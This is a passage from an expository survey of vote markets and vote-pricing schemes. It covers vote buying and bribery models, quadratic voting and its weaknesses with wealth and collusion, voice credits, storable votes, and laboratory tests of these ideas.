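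The equilibrium exists only if neither side has several members who all feel much more strongly than anyone on the other side. If stakes on both sides come from the same distribution, that condition almost always holds. With nine voters, three of them in the minority, and evenly spread stakes, it holds more than 98% of the time. But the 51 to 49 vote in which every opponent cares ten times as much as any supporter seems to violate the condition. The theory is therefore a strong argument against vote markets where intensity is unrelated to side, but it applies less to a minority that cares more as a group.

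### Organised markets and bargaining

Other economists have proposed markets that would help such a minority, but these need an organiser. Casella and Macé describe a model by Philipson and Snyder (1996) in which a floor manager sets prices, collects offers and carries out trades only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. The majority's members then share the minority's payment equally. Every sale is a Pareto improvement, because anyone who would lose from it can stop it.

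This market can produce the deal that the competitive one did not. Bob buys the consent of the whole majority instead of one vote at a time, so it no longer matters that the second vote is redundant. If he pays 26, Ann and Alex get 13 each.

A sale can happen only if the minority's total stake is greater than the number of people in the majority multiplied by the largest stake among them. Because the payments are equal, each one has to be high enough to satisfy the most reluctant seller. The condition holds for Ann and Bob, since Bob's 30 is more than twice Ann's 12. It also holds in the 51 to 49 vote, where the opponents have 490 units at stake and need to make only 51 payments of just over 1 unit. But if a single supporter stood to gain 10 units instead of 1, the 51 payments would total more than 510 units and there would be no sale, even though the measure would still leave the group 430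 units worse off. In an electorate of millions, at least one supporter would almost always have a stake large enough to prevent the sale.

Koford (1982) also concludes in favour of a market. In that model, two benevolent party leaders arrange trades together to maximise their members' combined gain. Leaders who bargain for their own side would probably miss some good deals. If neither knows how much the other side has at stake, each has a reason to bluff, and bluffing sometimes prevents a sale that would have helped both. But the majority's leader can always refuse a deal and let the vote go ahead. According to Casella and Macé, theory therefore predicts that the minority wins less often than it should, but that the group still does better than under majority rule.

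In a bargaining model by Iaryczower and Oliveros (2016), which Casella and Macé also discuss, three legislators meet in random pairs and make offers to each other. Sometimes one buys a vote only to resell it to the third. Unlike an ordinary dealer, this middleman may accept a loss, because the final buyer will use the vote for a policy that the middleman also wants.

### Sharing power in proportion to votes

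Another way to make the market work is to change how votes affect policy. In a power-sharing system, a party's influence is proportional to its share of the vote, so a party with 60% of the votes has 60% of the influence. Proportional representation works this way only if parliament's policies are compromises between the parties, because a party with 51% of the seats may otherwise win every vote in parliament.

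Power-sharing removes the sudden jump in influence at half the votes. If Ann, Alex and Bob shared power, each vote would shift the result by a third, which is worth 4 to Ann, 3.33 to Alex and 10 to Bob. At a price of 5, Ann and Alex would both sell and Bob would want both votes, so the market would clear.

| | Ann | Alex | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-sharing, no trade | 8 | 6.67 | −20 | −5.33 |
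| Bob buys both votes at 5 each | 5 | 5 | −10 | 0 |

The total rises, but Ann and Alex are both worse off than if nobody had traded. Each gets a fair price for their own vote but loses when the other sells. Neither could have prevented this by refusing to sell.

Xefteris and Ziros (2017), in *Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems*, show that this problem disappears if nobody knows anyone else's preferences and all of them come from the same distribution. Other people's trades are then as likely to help a voter as to hurt them, so the externalities cancel out on average. Since a voter can also choose not to trade, nobody expects to lose from the market. (A laboratory experiment by Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2021), in *Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems*, largely supports the theory.)

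The result changes if preferences are public. In *Strategic vote trading under complete information* (2018), Xefteris and Ziros find an equilibrium in which the strongest supporter of each party buys everyone else's votes. In a large electorate, the two parties then share power roughly in proportion to what those two people have at stake. In the electorate of 100 against 901 voters, each side would get about half the power, whereas the smaller side would get a tenth without trading. Power-sharing makes the market work, but everyone can expect to gain only if voters don't know each other's views. In most elections, people know fairly well which groups are on which side.

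All these models take the options on the ballot as fixed. *The 'Invisible Hand' of Vote Markets* (Xefteris and Ziros, 2022) instead lets two parties that care only about winning choose their policies. Both parties adopt the median voter's preferred policy when there is no vote market, but move to the midpoint between the two most extreme voters when there is one. If five voters want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the market would lead both parties to propose 50% instead of 20%. Since the parties then offer the same policy, nobody has a reason to buy or sell a vote, so the market's influence on the result would be hard to see in records of sales.

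### An outside buyer who pays almost nothing

Candidates, companies and lobby groups may also want to buy votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) finds that an outsider can control a group's decision for almost nothing if the outsider can pay a different amount for a vote that turns out to be pivotal.

A draft of the paper, Dal Bó (2004), gives the example of three neighbours who own a green area together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and fill it with houses. The sale needs two votes out of three. Suppose each neighbour would lose 1,000 dollars from it. The developer offers each neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus 1,000 dollars if that vote is pivotal. The table shows what one neighbour gets.

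| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | +$0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | +$0.01 |
| Both yes | −$1,000 | −$999.99 |

Voting yes is one cent better in every row. In the middle row, this neighbour's yes vote makes the sale go ahead, but the extra 1,000 dollars makes up for the loss. All three neighbours therefore vote yes. The sale passes three to nothing and would still pass two to one if any one of them had voted no, so nobody's vote is pivotal and the developer never has to pay the 1,000 dollars. Together, the neighbours receive three cents and lose 3,000 dollars.

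The three neighbours are much cheaper to buy than a single owner would have been. A single owner would have demanded 1,000 dollars, because the sale couldn't happen without that owner's consent. The tactic works on a group of any size, under any voting rule short of unanimity, and even if the developer gains only 50 dollars from the whole project. Talking it over doesn't help the neighbours, because each would still gain a cent by breaking a promise to vote no.

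Here all the voters approve the sale even though they agree that it is bad. This is worse than the earlier examples of harmful trades, in which the traders at least gained, as Ann and Ben did at Cara's expense.

The developer has to see how each neighbour voted, and they have to believe that the developer would really pay 1,000 dollars for a pivotal vote. Dal Bó looks at several changes that would make the decision more expensive to buy:

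- If the developer can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote, or a fixed sum if the sale passes, the price rises to about 2,000 dollars. The developer has to compensate two neighbours in full.
- Under a unanimity rule every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer has to compensate all three.
- If voting yes has a personal cost, such as the anger of friends or a legislator's constituents, the developer has to cover that too. At 200 dollars a person, the price would be about 600 dollars.
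- The neighbours could sign a contract in advance that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties do something similar for legislators.
- The group could let any one member switch the decision to a unanimity rule after hearing the offers. A harmful sale would then fail.

A secret ballot would also rule out the pivotal bribe, though it would remove the personal cost of voting yes at the same time.

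Simpler offers can still be fairly cheap if the buyer makes them to enough people. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find that the buyer's best strategy is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. In their model, a larger committee costs less to buy, but a higher majority requirement and differences of opinion among members raise the cost.

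*Buying voters* (2024) shows how much this can save with a three-member example. Each member would lose between 0 and 1,000 dollars from a proposal, with every amount equally likely, and only the member knows the figure. Members accept a bribe if it is more than their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the result. The buyer has to offer the most when members accept only if their loss is below 667 dollars. A member with a loss of exactly 667 dollars then has a four in nine chance of casting the deciding vote, and would want 296 dollars. If the buyer offers everyone slightly more than that, members at any such cutoff, and those with slightly larger losses, would also accept, so all three take the bribe. The buyer pays about 890 dollars in total for a proposal that costs the three members a combined 1,500 dollars on average.

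Approaching people one at a time needn't cost more. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2020) study a leader who approaches committee members in turn. When the leader promises to pay only if the policy passes, a vote costs nearly zero. Paying up front can cost much more per vote, but leaves the leader better off overall.

### Rival buyers

If votes were this cheap, other buyers would want them too. Dal Bó accepts that a buyer can't control the vote for free when rivals are already competing, but argues that this can still happen if entering the competition costs even a little.

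Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, consider two buyers who move in turn, where the losing side always has a last chance to win votes back. They find that buying more than a bare majority is often cheaper than buying just a bare majority. Suppose that five legislators don't care about a bill and that an opponent will spend up to 30 units to defeat it. The bill's supporter has to pay the legislators enough that the opponent can't defeat it with 30 units.

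| Legislators bought | Number the opponent must win back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 50 |

With only three legislators on the supporter's side, the opponent needs to win back just one, so the supporter has to pay each of them as much as the opponent's whole budget. Buying extra votes makes each vote cheaper to protect. In a legislature of 101 members, protecting a bare majority would cost 51 times the opponent's budget, while buying everyone would cost less than twice that budget.

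A bare majority can still be the best choice if the remaining members strongly dislike the bill. If the fourth and fifth legislators each wanted 100 units to consider it, the supporter would do better to pay 90 for the first three. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) pointed out that Groseclose and Snyder's original condition for when this happens was wrong. *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (Groseclose and Snyder, 2000) accepted the correction and showed that the condition holds if the winning buyer leaves at least one member of the coalition unpaid.

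Votes are expensive in this model because the first buyer can bid only once and has to deter every possible counteroffer. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, instead let two parties keep raising their offers until one gives up. They compare cash, which a party pays for each vote it receives even if it loses, with campaign promises, which it has to keep only if it wins.

In their example, two voters prefer party X, by 3.1 and 2.1 units, and a third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and the parties can offer only whole units.

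With promises, Y needs to win over one of X's supporters, and the cheaper one would switch for 3 units. X responds by promising that voter 1 unit, Y raises its offer to 4, and X raises its offer to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than the election is worth to it, so X wins and owes the voter 2 units.

With cash, Y wins by offering 1 unit per vote and buying two votes. If X matched the offer, Y would raise its own to 2 units per vote, which X can't afford. X would then lose the election and still have to pay for the vote it had bought, so it never bids. Dekel and colleagues assume that no voter expects their vote to be pivotal, so voters sell to the higher bidder whatever their own preferences. That assumption is hard to believe with three voters but reasonable in a large election.

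More generally, when parties buy votes with cash, the party that values winning more will win, or the party with the larger budget if money is limited. It pays voters very little because its rival has no reason to start a bidding war and lose. A losing party doesn't have to pay for its promises, so it can promise up to its limit and force the winner to offer more. The promised benefits go to voters near the middle, whose support is cheapest to change. Dekel and colleagues conclude that voters tend to receive much more from promises than from cash.

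Neither promises nor cash reliably leads to the option with the largest total benefit. When parties compete with promises, the outcome depends on voters near the middle, regardless of how strongly everyone else feels. When they compete with cash, voters' preferences matter only if the value each party places on winning reflects what its supporters would gain. It could if supporters donated in proportion to their stakes, but a party may equally be bidding for the profits a few insiders would make from being in power.

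The low cash prices also depend on each party knowing roughly how much the other will spend. In a similar auction for a single item, Dekel and colleagues found an equilibrium in which the bidders make large payments, and they think the same could happen in an election.

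## Theory of quadratic voting and vote budgets

In a vote market, people buy votes from other voters. An organiser such as a government could instead sell votes itself and then share the money among everyone. Nobody would have to give up a vote, and the organiser could choose how the price changes as a person buys more. Quadratic voting is the best-known proposal of this kind.

### Why the price has to rise

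In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) first consider what happens if every vote costs 1 dollar. One voter, Pro, would gain 1,000 dollars from a project, and another, Con, would lose 50. Both think that each vote they buy shifts the project's chances by one percentage point, so a vote is worth 10 dollars to Pro and 50 cents to Con. Pro keeps buying until more votes hardly change the odds, and Con buys none. Thirty people like Con would lose 1,500 dollars between them, but they would still buy no votes and the project would pass.

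Quadratic voting charges the square of the number of votes.

| Votes | Cost of the last vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 6 | 11 | 36 |
| 7 | 13 | 49 |
| 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 9 | 17 | 81 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 |

The first vote is cheap enough for people who care only a little to buy it, and each additional vote costs more, so everyone eventually stops buying. If each vote is worth 10 dollars to someone, they buy five, because the fifth costs 9 dollars and the sixth costs 11. If each vote is worth 20 dollars, they buy ten.

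More generally, suppose that v votes cost kv², where k sets the overall price level. A voter gains x if their side wins, and believes that each vote raises that side's chance of winning by p.

1. On average, v votes bring the voter pvx, which leaves pvx − kv² after paying for them.
2. One more vote always adds px to the benefit. It adds about 2kv to the cost, which is the derivative of kv².
3. The voter stops buying when the two are equal, at px = 2kv.
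4. The number of votes is therefore v = px/2k.

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Adding up votes then amounts to adding up gains and losses, so the side with more at stake wins. In the 51 to 49 vote where opponents care ten times as much as supporters, the measure fails by 490 votes to 51.

Posner and Weyl work through an example with 30 people in three groups of ten, where p is one in a hundred. The organiser returns the money in equal shares.

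| Group | Gain or loss each | Votes each | Payment | Refund | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +1,600 | 8 for | 64 | 28 | +1,564 |
| Strong opponents | −800 | 4 against | 16 | 28 | −788 |
| Mild opponents | −400 | 2 against | 4 | 28 | −376 |

The project passes by 80 votes to 60 and makes the group as a whole 4,000 better off, whereas it would have lost 20 to 10 under majority rule. The refunds cover only a small part of the opponents' losses, so the outcome is not a Pareto improvement.

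Raising the number of votes to a power other than two to set their price would give strength of preference a different weight. *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris, 2021) proves that if v votes cost v to the power κ, a large electorate decides as if each voter's weight were proportional to (willingness to pay)^(1/(κ − 1)). In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the people would each pay 10 to have an option adopted, and the other three quarters would each pay 1 to stop it.

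| Cost of v votes | Votes a supporter buys for each vote an opponent buys | Result, supporters to opponents |
|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | 100 | 100 to 3 |
| v squared | 10 | 10 to 3 |
| v cubed | 3.2 | 3.2 to 3 |
| v to the power 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 to 3 |

When the cost of votes is the number bought raised to a power, a higher power brings the result closer to majority rule. As the power falls towards 1, the number of people on each side stops mattering and the side with the strongest individual preferences wins. Only a power of 2 makes influence proportional to willingness to pay.

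The idea is older than its name. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard suggested quadratic charges in the 1970s as a way to decide how much of a public good to provide. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave the first version of the argument that the charge has to be quadratic. Their scheme covered several public goods at once, used no money, and relied on repeated rounds that they conjectured would lead to the best outcome. Glen Weyl found the argument independently and applied it to yes-or-no votes in 2012, and the legal scholar Eric Posner then helped him turn it into a proposal for democratic politics. (The two also founded a company to commercialise it.)

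### What the theorems prove

The derivation assumes that every voter faces the same p. But p depends on how many votes everyone else buys, so the theorems have to show that the assumption is close enough to true.

In *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) study voters who are equally likely to be on either side, with stakes distributed the same way on both. They derive the quadratic rule differently, starting from a tax that charges people for the expected effect of their votes on others. In a large electorate, this tax becomes proportional to the square of a person's bid. They show that if everyone else buys votes in proportion to their stakes, each voter's best choice is to do the same, and that total welfare is as high as possible when everyone does.

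Majority rule falls short of this even when neither side cares more on average, because the smaller side can still, by chance, include more of the voters with the strongest preferences. If stakes follow a bell curve, majority rule in a large electorate achieves about 80% of the possible gain over a coin toss. If three quarters of voters have 10 units at stake and one quarter have 70, it achieves about 69%.

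Goeree and Zhang also find that nearly everyone can expect to do better than under majority rule. People with a lot at stake gain influence, and people with little at stake gain from the refunds. Those in between, whose stakes are about typical, gain almost nothing. The rule is also fully efficient with two voters, and their calculations for groups of intermediate size show only a slight loss. (They tested it in a laboratory too, where most groups chose it over majority voting.)

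Lalley and Weyl prove a more general result in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), which also applies when one side has more at stake on average. They assume that each voter's stake is drawn independently from a bounded distribution that everyone knows, and that the election outcome is slightly uncertain near a tie, as it might be if a recount were possible. As the electorate grows, the expected welfare loss approaches zero in every equilibrium where people with the same stake buy the same number of votes.

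Their proof is complicated because p is not the same for everyone. Suppose k is 1, one side has more at stake overall, and nobody stands to gain or lose more than 10,000 dollars. If the stronger side led by only 10 votes, an opponent could overturn the result for little more than 100 dollars, and many would. If it led by 1,000 votes, overturning the result would cost a million dollars and nobody would try. But then extra votes would be pointless, so the stronger side would buy fewer. The lead therefore settles near 100 votes, where only an opponent with close to 10,000 dollars at stake would consider buying enough votes to overturn the result.

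Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists. A single extremist would overturn the decision even if the other side had far more at stake in total. But only people at the very edge of the range would do this, and the chance that the electorate contains one is roughly inversely proportional to its size.

These theorems are about choices between two options. According to Casella and Macé, Eguia and colleagues (2019) extended the efficiency result to several options, with people buying votes for or against each one, but assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) bounds how much welfare this version of the rule can lose.

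### Purchases close to zero

The lead of 100 votes in the last example stays the same however many people vote. With a million voters, a typical person would buy less than a thousandth of a vote and pay far less than a thousandth of a cent. They would buy more if the two sides were evenly balanced, but someone with a typical stake of 5,000 dollars would still spend only about 1 dollar.

Kaplow and Kominers (2017), whose criticism Casella and Macé report, point out that when purchases are this small, voters may be buying for reasons other than the chance of changing the result. A voter who spends 5 dollars because it feels good to support a cause has spent many times what the theory predicts. The same problem arises with the idea that turnout measures intensity.

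Changing k doesn't help. If the organiser cuts the price, everybody buys more votes and each vote matters less, so voters who estimate p correctly spend the same amount of money as before. A low price would lead some people to spend significant sums, as Casella and Macé suggest, only if voters overestimated p and did not revise their estimate when votes became cheaper.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, replies that the rule can work well despite considerable misjudgement. When the two sides are balanced and people overestimate p to different degrees, or buy votes partly to express themselves, the result depends on how much these tendencies vary between people. If they vary around an average of 1 with standard deviation s, the group gets 1/√(1 + s²) of the possible gain over a coin toss. If stakes follow a bell curve, quadratic voting does better than majority rule as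 long as s is below about 0.75.

This calculation assumes that misjudgement is unrelated to which side people are on or how much they have at stake. If a campaign convinced one side that the race was twice as close as the other side believed, each dollar at stake on that side would count double. Weyl finds a milder version of this problem when voters are unsure how opinion is divided. People treat their own view as a small clue to what others think, so supporters of the likely loser expect a closer race and buy more votes. On a scale where always choosing the worse option counts as a 100% loss, the loss in Weyl's examples never exceeds 5%. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, the loss is 4% under quadratic voting and 47% under majority rule.

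Weyl's paper presents approximate results without proofs. He labels a result a "claim" if he is at least 90% confident he could prove it, and a "conjecture" if he is about 75% confident.

### Rich and poor voters

Most of these theorems measure stakes in money and assume that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Eguia and Xefteris drop this assumption and find that quadratic voting maximises total willingness to pay, which rises with wealth. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, people who feel equally strongly have influence in proportion to their incomes. In 2019, an American household at the 80th percentile had an income of 142,000 dollars and one at the 20th had 28,000 dollars, so the richer household would have about five times the influence. If the price of votes rose with the fourth power of their number instead of the square, the ratio would be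 1.7.

One of Posner and Weyl's answers is that a single rich person can't buy an election, because the price of votes rises so steeply. Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former prime minister of Italy, would have had to pay 2.5 billion euros for 50,000 votes, less than 0.2% of the total in an Italian general election. This is a good answer to the fear of a lone billionaire, but it doesn't apply to millions of well-off people who each buy a few more votes than their poorer neighbours. Posner and Weyl also say that the rich are often on both sides of an issue, in which case their extra votes partly cancel out, but this wouldn't happen on issues that divide rich from poor.

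Another answer is that the rich pay for their influence and the refunds pass this money on to everyone else, but in a national vote poor people would receive almost nothing for the influence they give up. Eguia and Xefteris find that individual payments shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, while the five-to-one difference in influence remains.

Posner and Weyl also argue that the rich couldn't use the rule to take money from the poor. They imagine a law that takes 1 dollar from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives 50 dollars to each person in the top 1%. There are 50 losers for every winner, so the two sides have the same amount at stake. By the formula they would buy equal numbers of votes, and any cost of collecting the money would defeat the law. But the same reasoning applies to a tax on the rich that benefits the poor. Posner and Weyl expect such taxes to pass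 anyway because people value insurance against becoming poor and because some rich people care about the poor. A poor majority that can vote for redistribution under one person one vote would have to rely on those motives under quadratic voting.

Posner and Weyl's main example shows that the result can depend on ability to pay. California's Proposition 8 banned same-sex marriage in 2008 by 52% to 48%. Posner and Weyl suppose that most votes would have cancelled out, leaving two groups. Supporters making up 8% of voters would each pay up to 6,000 dollars to win, and gay and lesbian opponents making up 4% would each pay up to 20,000. If p is one in a thousand, each supporter buys 3 votes and each opponent buys 10, so the ban fails by 40 to 24. But if the opponents cared just as much and could afford only 10,000 dollars each, they would buy 5 votes each and lose by 24 to 20. Posner and Weyl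 accept that the rule would not have stopped the ban if the gay and lesbian population had been too small or too poor, but reply that courts and majorities don't reliably protect minorities either.

Their more general defence is that rich people already buy influence through lobbying and campaign spending. Berlusconi won several elections with the help of his wealth and his control of the media. They expect campaigns under quadratic voting to spend less on winning over indifferent voters, who would buy few votes even after changing sides. But a rich donor could still pay for advertising and could also buy extra votes. According to Casella and Macé, Laurence and Sher (2017) see large spending on votes as a threat to the rule's democratic legitimacy. The influence money already has doesn't remove that objection, because quadratic voting would make buying influence an official part of voting.

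The organiser could correct for wealth by charging richer people more. Posner and Weyl suggest charging a share of income rather than a dollar amount. In Eguia and Xefteris's example, the household on 142,000 dollars would have to pay about five times as much for the same number of votes. This requires reliable information on everyone's means, and Eguia and Xefteris doubt that it would always be practical.

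### Collusion and false identities

The rising price of extra votes gives people a reason to share their purchases. Suppose two voters agree on issues A and B, but the first cares mainly about A and the second mainly about B. Acting alone, each would spend 4 credits from their budget on their favourite issue.

| | Votes on A | Votes on B | Credits each spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spends 4 credits on their favourite issue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
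| Each spends 1 credit on both issues | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

They get the same votes and save 2 credits each, which they can spend on something else. Casella and Macé, who give this example, compare it to logrolling. As with logrolling, the deal hurts people outside it, whose votes now count for less.

A secret ballot makes the deal harder to enforce. The first voter could promise to cooperate and then spend 4 credits on issue A, which would give issue A 3 votes in total. The second voter has the same incentive to break the deal.

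People who share a goal gain even more. A member who acts alone ignores how their votes benefit the rest of the group. If ten people with equal stakes would each buy 3 votes alone, their best joint plan is for each to buy 30, giving the group 300 votes instead of 30. In general, a group of M people who coordinate perfectly buys M times as many votes as its members would separately.

The economist Robin Hanson raised this worry in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that under ordinary voting, organising a group helps its members turn out and learn about the issues, but these gains stop once they all vote and know what they want. Under quadratic voting, a larger group also has a reason to buy more votes per member. Hanson later added that vote trading within a group brings growing gains under both systems. A reader replied that one person one vote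 makes collusion more tempting, because it is as if the price of extra votes rose infinitely fast. Sharing a purchase does save more when the price is steeper, but ten people who agree still have only ten votes under one person one vote, while under quadratic voting they can have the influence of a hundred.

Weyl estimates how large a conspiracy would have to be to do serious damage in an electorate the size of California's. The worst case is a conspiracy of the people who feel most strongly on the side with less at stake.

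| Situation | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody expects the group, and its members keep their promises | 3 to 7 people |
| Nobody expects the group, but members can break their promises | Nearly 100 people |
| Other voters know that such a group may exist and buy more votes in response | About 1,000 people |
| One person uses false identities that nobody expects | 12 to 24 identities |
| One person uses false identities that others expect | Hundreds of thousands of identities |

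The estimates depend on how common very large stakes are. When stakes have an upper limit, as in Lalley and Weyl's theorem, even two people could do damage if nobody expected them to act together. Weyl argues that a conspiracy of 1,000 people would be hard to hide from the authorities, but parties, unions and churches openly organise far more people. A law against collusion would have to distinguish a party's advice on how many votes to buy from an illegal agreement.

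False identities have the same effect as sharing. Someone with 100 dollars can buy 10 votes under one name, or 20 votes by spending 25 dollars under each of four names. The rule therefore needs a reliable register of voters. This is a particular problem for blockchain organisations whose members vote with tokens held in anonymous accounts.

In *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) analyse rules that give members votes equal to the square root of their tokens. They prove that the largest holder has a smaller share of the votes, and the smallest holder a larger share, than under one vote per token. If three members hold 81, 16 and 4 tokens, their shares change from 80%, 16% and 4% to 60%, 27% and 13%. This reduces the influence of wealth, but votes still depend on how much members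 own rather than how much they care about a proposal.

In one version of Kovalchuk and colleagues' rule, members can use all their votes on every proposal. This version seems vulnerable to false identities, although they state that it is not. A member with 100 tokens gets 10 votes on each proposal, but could get 20 by dividing the tokens equally between four accounts. Kovalchuk and colleagues also warn that people who vote last could exploit what they know about earlier votes, and recommend keeping ballots private.

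### Voice credits

As a fallback for anyone who still objects to the influence of money, Posner and Weyl propose replacing it with an artificial currency. Everyone gets the same number of voice credits to spread over several issues, and v votes on an issue cost v² credits. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, also describe the rule in terms of these credits. Voters gain influence on one issue by giving up influence on others, so a rich person has no advantage.

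Suppose a voter has 100 credits and two issues to decide, with 8 units at stake on the first and 6 on the second. The best choice is to spend 64 credits on the first and 36 on the second, which buys 8 votes and 6 votes. In general, if a voter has C credits and stakes x₁, x₂ and so on, the number of votes on issue j is

vⱼ = xⱼ × √C / √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

so votes are again proportional to stakes.

However, someone with 80 and 60 units at stake would also cast 8 votes and 6 votes. Credits show which issues matter most to a voter, but not whether that voter has more at stake overall than other people. Casella and Macé therefore state the efficiency result for voters whose overall stakes are similar, a condition that is more likely to hold if the credits cover many issues. Alternatively, we can measure each person's stakes relative to their own total and give everyone equal weight. This avoids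 comparing one person's losses with another's, but it would treat someone who could lose a home as having no more at stake than someone with only minor concerns.

The formula also assumes that a vote is equally likely to decide every issue. If the second contest were closer, so that a vote was twice as likely to decide it, the first voter would do better to spend 31 credits on the first issue and 69 on the second. The votes would then no longer reflect the first issue's greater importance to that voter. According to Casella and Macé, nobody had rigorously analysed how voters would behave in equilibrium across several elections. They think the rule could still work well if people ignored these subtleties and divided their credits according to how important each issue was to them.

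Credits are no use for a single yes-or-no question. Voters would have nothing else to spend them on, so everyone would use their whole budget and the result would be the same as under majority rule.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) connects voice credits with quadratic funding, a rule for topping up donations to public projects. A project's funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so four donations of 1 dollar bring it 16 dollars, while a single donation of 4 dollars brings it 4 dollars. If the donations were voice credits, they would buy 4 votes and 2 votes, the square roots of the two funding totals. The paper proposes turning its modified version of quadratic funding into a voting rule in the same way, by taking the square root of the funding formula.

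### Storable votes

In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler budget, called storable votes. Each person has a fixed stock of votes to spread over several decisions, and casting two votes on one decision uses up twice as much of the stock as casting one.

Suppose a committee of five has two proposals to decide and each member has two votes. Three members mildly favour the first proposal and cast one vote each for it. The other two strongly oppose it and cast both their votes against it, so it fails four votes to three. If the three supporters also cared strongly, they would cast both their votes and win six to four. A minority can win only if it casts more votes than the majority, which usually means its members care more.

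The constant price removes the discount for sharing that helped the two voters in the collusion example. If each of them had two storable votes, their favourite issues would get two votes each whether or not they cooperated. But a constant price also brings back the problem with selling votes for 1 dollar each. In a large electorate, a second vote on an issue is worth about as much as the first, so people do best to put all their votes on the issue they care about most.

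Casella and Macé recommend giving each person one regular vote on every proposal, plus a single bonus vote to use on any one of them. Drawing on Casella and Gelman (2008), they report that in a large electorate this gives higher expected welfare than majority rule, because people are slightly more likely to win on the issue that matters most to them.

A simple example with two proposals shows how large the gain might be. Each voter is equally likely to be on either side of both, and stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With a bonus vote of the same weight as a regular vote, the expected gain over a coin toss is about 5% larger than under majority rule. With votes exactly proportional to stakes, it would be about 15% larger. Casella and Macé state their result for a bonus vote of any weight, but in this example a bonus vote worth more than six regular votes does worse than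 majority rule, because people then have so little say on the proposal where they don't use it that they almost drop out of that decision.

The result depends on symmetry. Casella and Macé assume that stakes are independent across voters and proposals, that supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average, and that no proposal is more likely than another to be popular. Under these assumptions, the bonus vote can change the outcome only in close contests. If 55% of a large electorate support a proposal, they will also cast about 55% of the bonus votes on it, so the outcome stays the same.

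Without symmetry, the bonus vote can do more good or cause harm. It helps if an intense minority uses it against a majority that hardly cares. But suppose 60 people would each gain 5 units from a proposal and 40 would each lose 4. The proposal would pass under majority rule and leave the group 140 units better off. If the supporters use their bonus votes on something they care about even more, while the opponents use theirs on this proposal, it fails by 80 votes to 60.

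Storable votes can also help a minority that loses on every issue. Such a group can't gain from logrolling, because none of its votes is pivotal and it has nothing to offer in exchange. With storable votes, it can concentrate its votes on one decision and sometimes win.

When voters have a budget of votes, whoever controls the agenda might try to get them to use up their votes early. Casella (2011) studies a model in which each voter has a single bonus vote and the choice of agenda is part of the game. Casella and Macé report that in models of this kind the agenda setter gains an advantage, but the other voters don't lose much.

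## Laboratory experiments on traded and priced votes

Theories of vote trading are hard to test on real elections because trades rarely leave a public record and nobody can see how much each voter has at stake. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign the stakes. They might tell a participant that outcome X is worth 400 points and outcome Y nothing, and then pay out the points in cash. Because they know everyone's stakes, they can compare what a group earned with what it would have earned under majority rule, or if the side with more at stake had always won.

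### A vote market with five or nine traders

Casella and colleagues tested their model of a vote market, the one with Ann, Alex and Bob, on students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2009. They ran four sessions with five participants and four with nine. A computer gave each person one vote, a value between 1 and 1,000 points, and a preferred outcome chosen as if by coin toss. Participants knew their own value and preference but nobody else's. They had two minutes to post and accept offers to buy or sell votes, while their screens showed how many votes everyone held. The computer then cast each vote for its owner's preferred outcome. Each session lasted 20 rounds, and the values changed after every five rounds.

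The theory predicts a range of prices because people differ in how much they dislike risk. Someone who buys a majority is sure of the result, while a seller gets the result they want only if the buyer wants it too. The low end of the range applies to people who don't mind risk, and the high end, which is twice as much, to people who won't accept any. Each pair of highest values appeared in two sets of values, so the last column of the table gives two estimates of where the price was heading.

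| Group size | Two highest values | Predicted price | Estimated long-run prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 957 and 903 | 151 to 302 | 233 and 242 |
| 5 | 753 and 501 | 84 to 168 | 117 and 162 |
| 9 | 957 and 903 | 90 to 180 | 196 and 200 |
| 9 | 753 and 501 | 50 to 100 | 136 and 143 |

Prices started high and fell as participants gained experience. Allowing for statistical error, six of the eight estimates are consistent with the theory, and the two in the last row are slightly too high. Two minutes may not have been long enough for nine people to find the right price. In three of the four rows the two estimates are within 10 points of each other, which fits the prediction that only the second-highest value affects the price.

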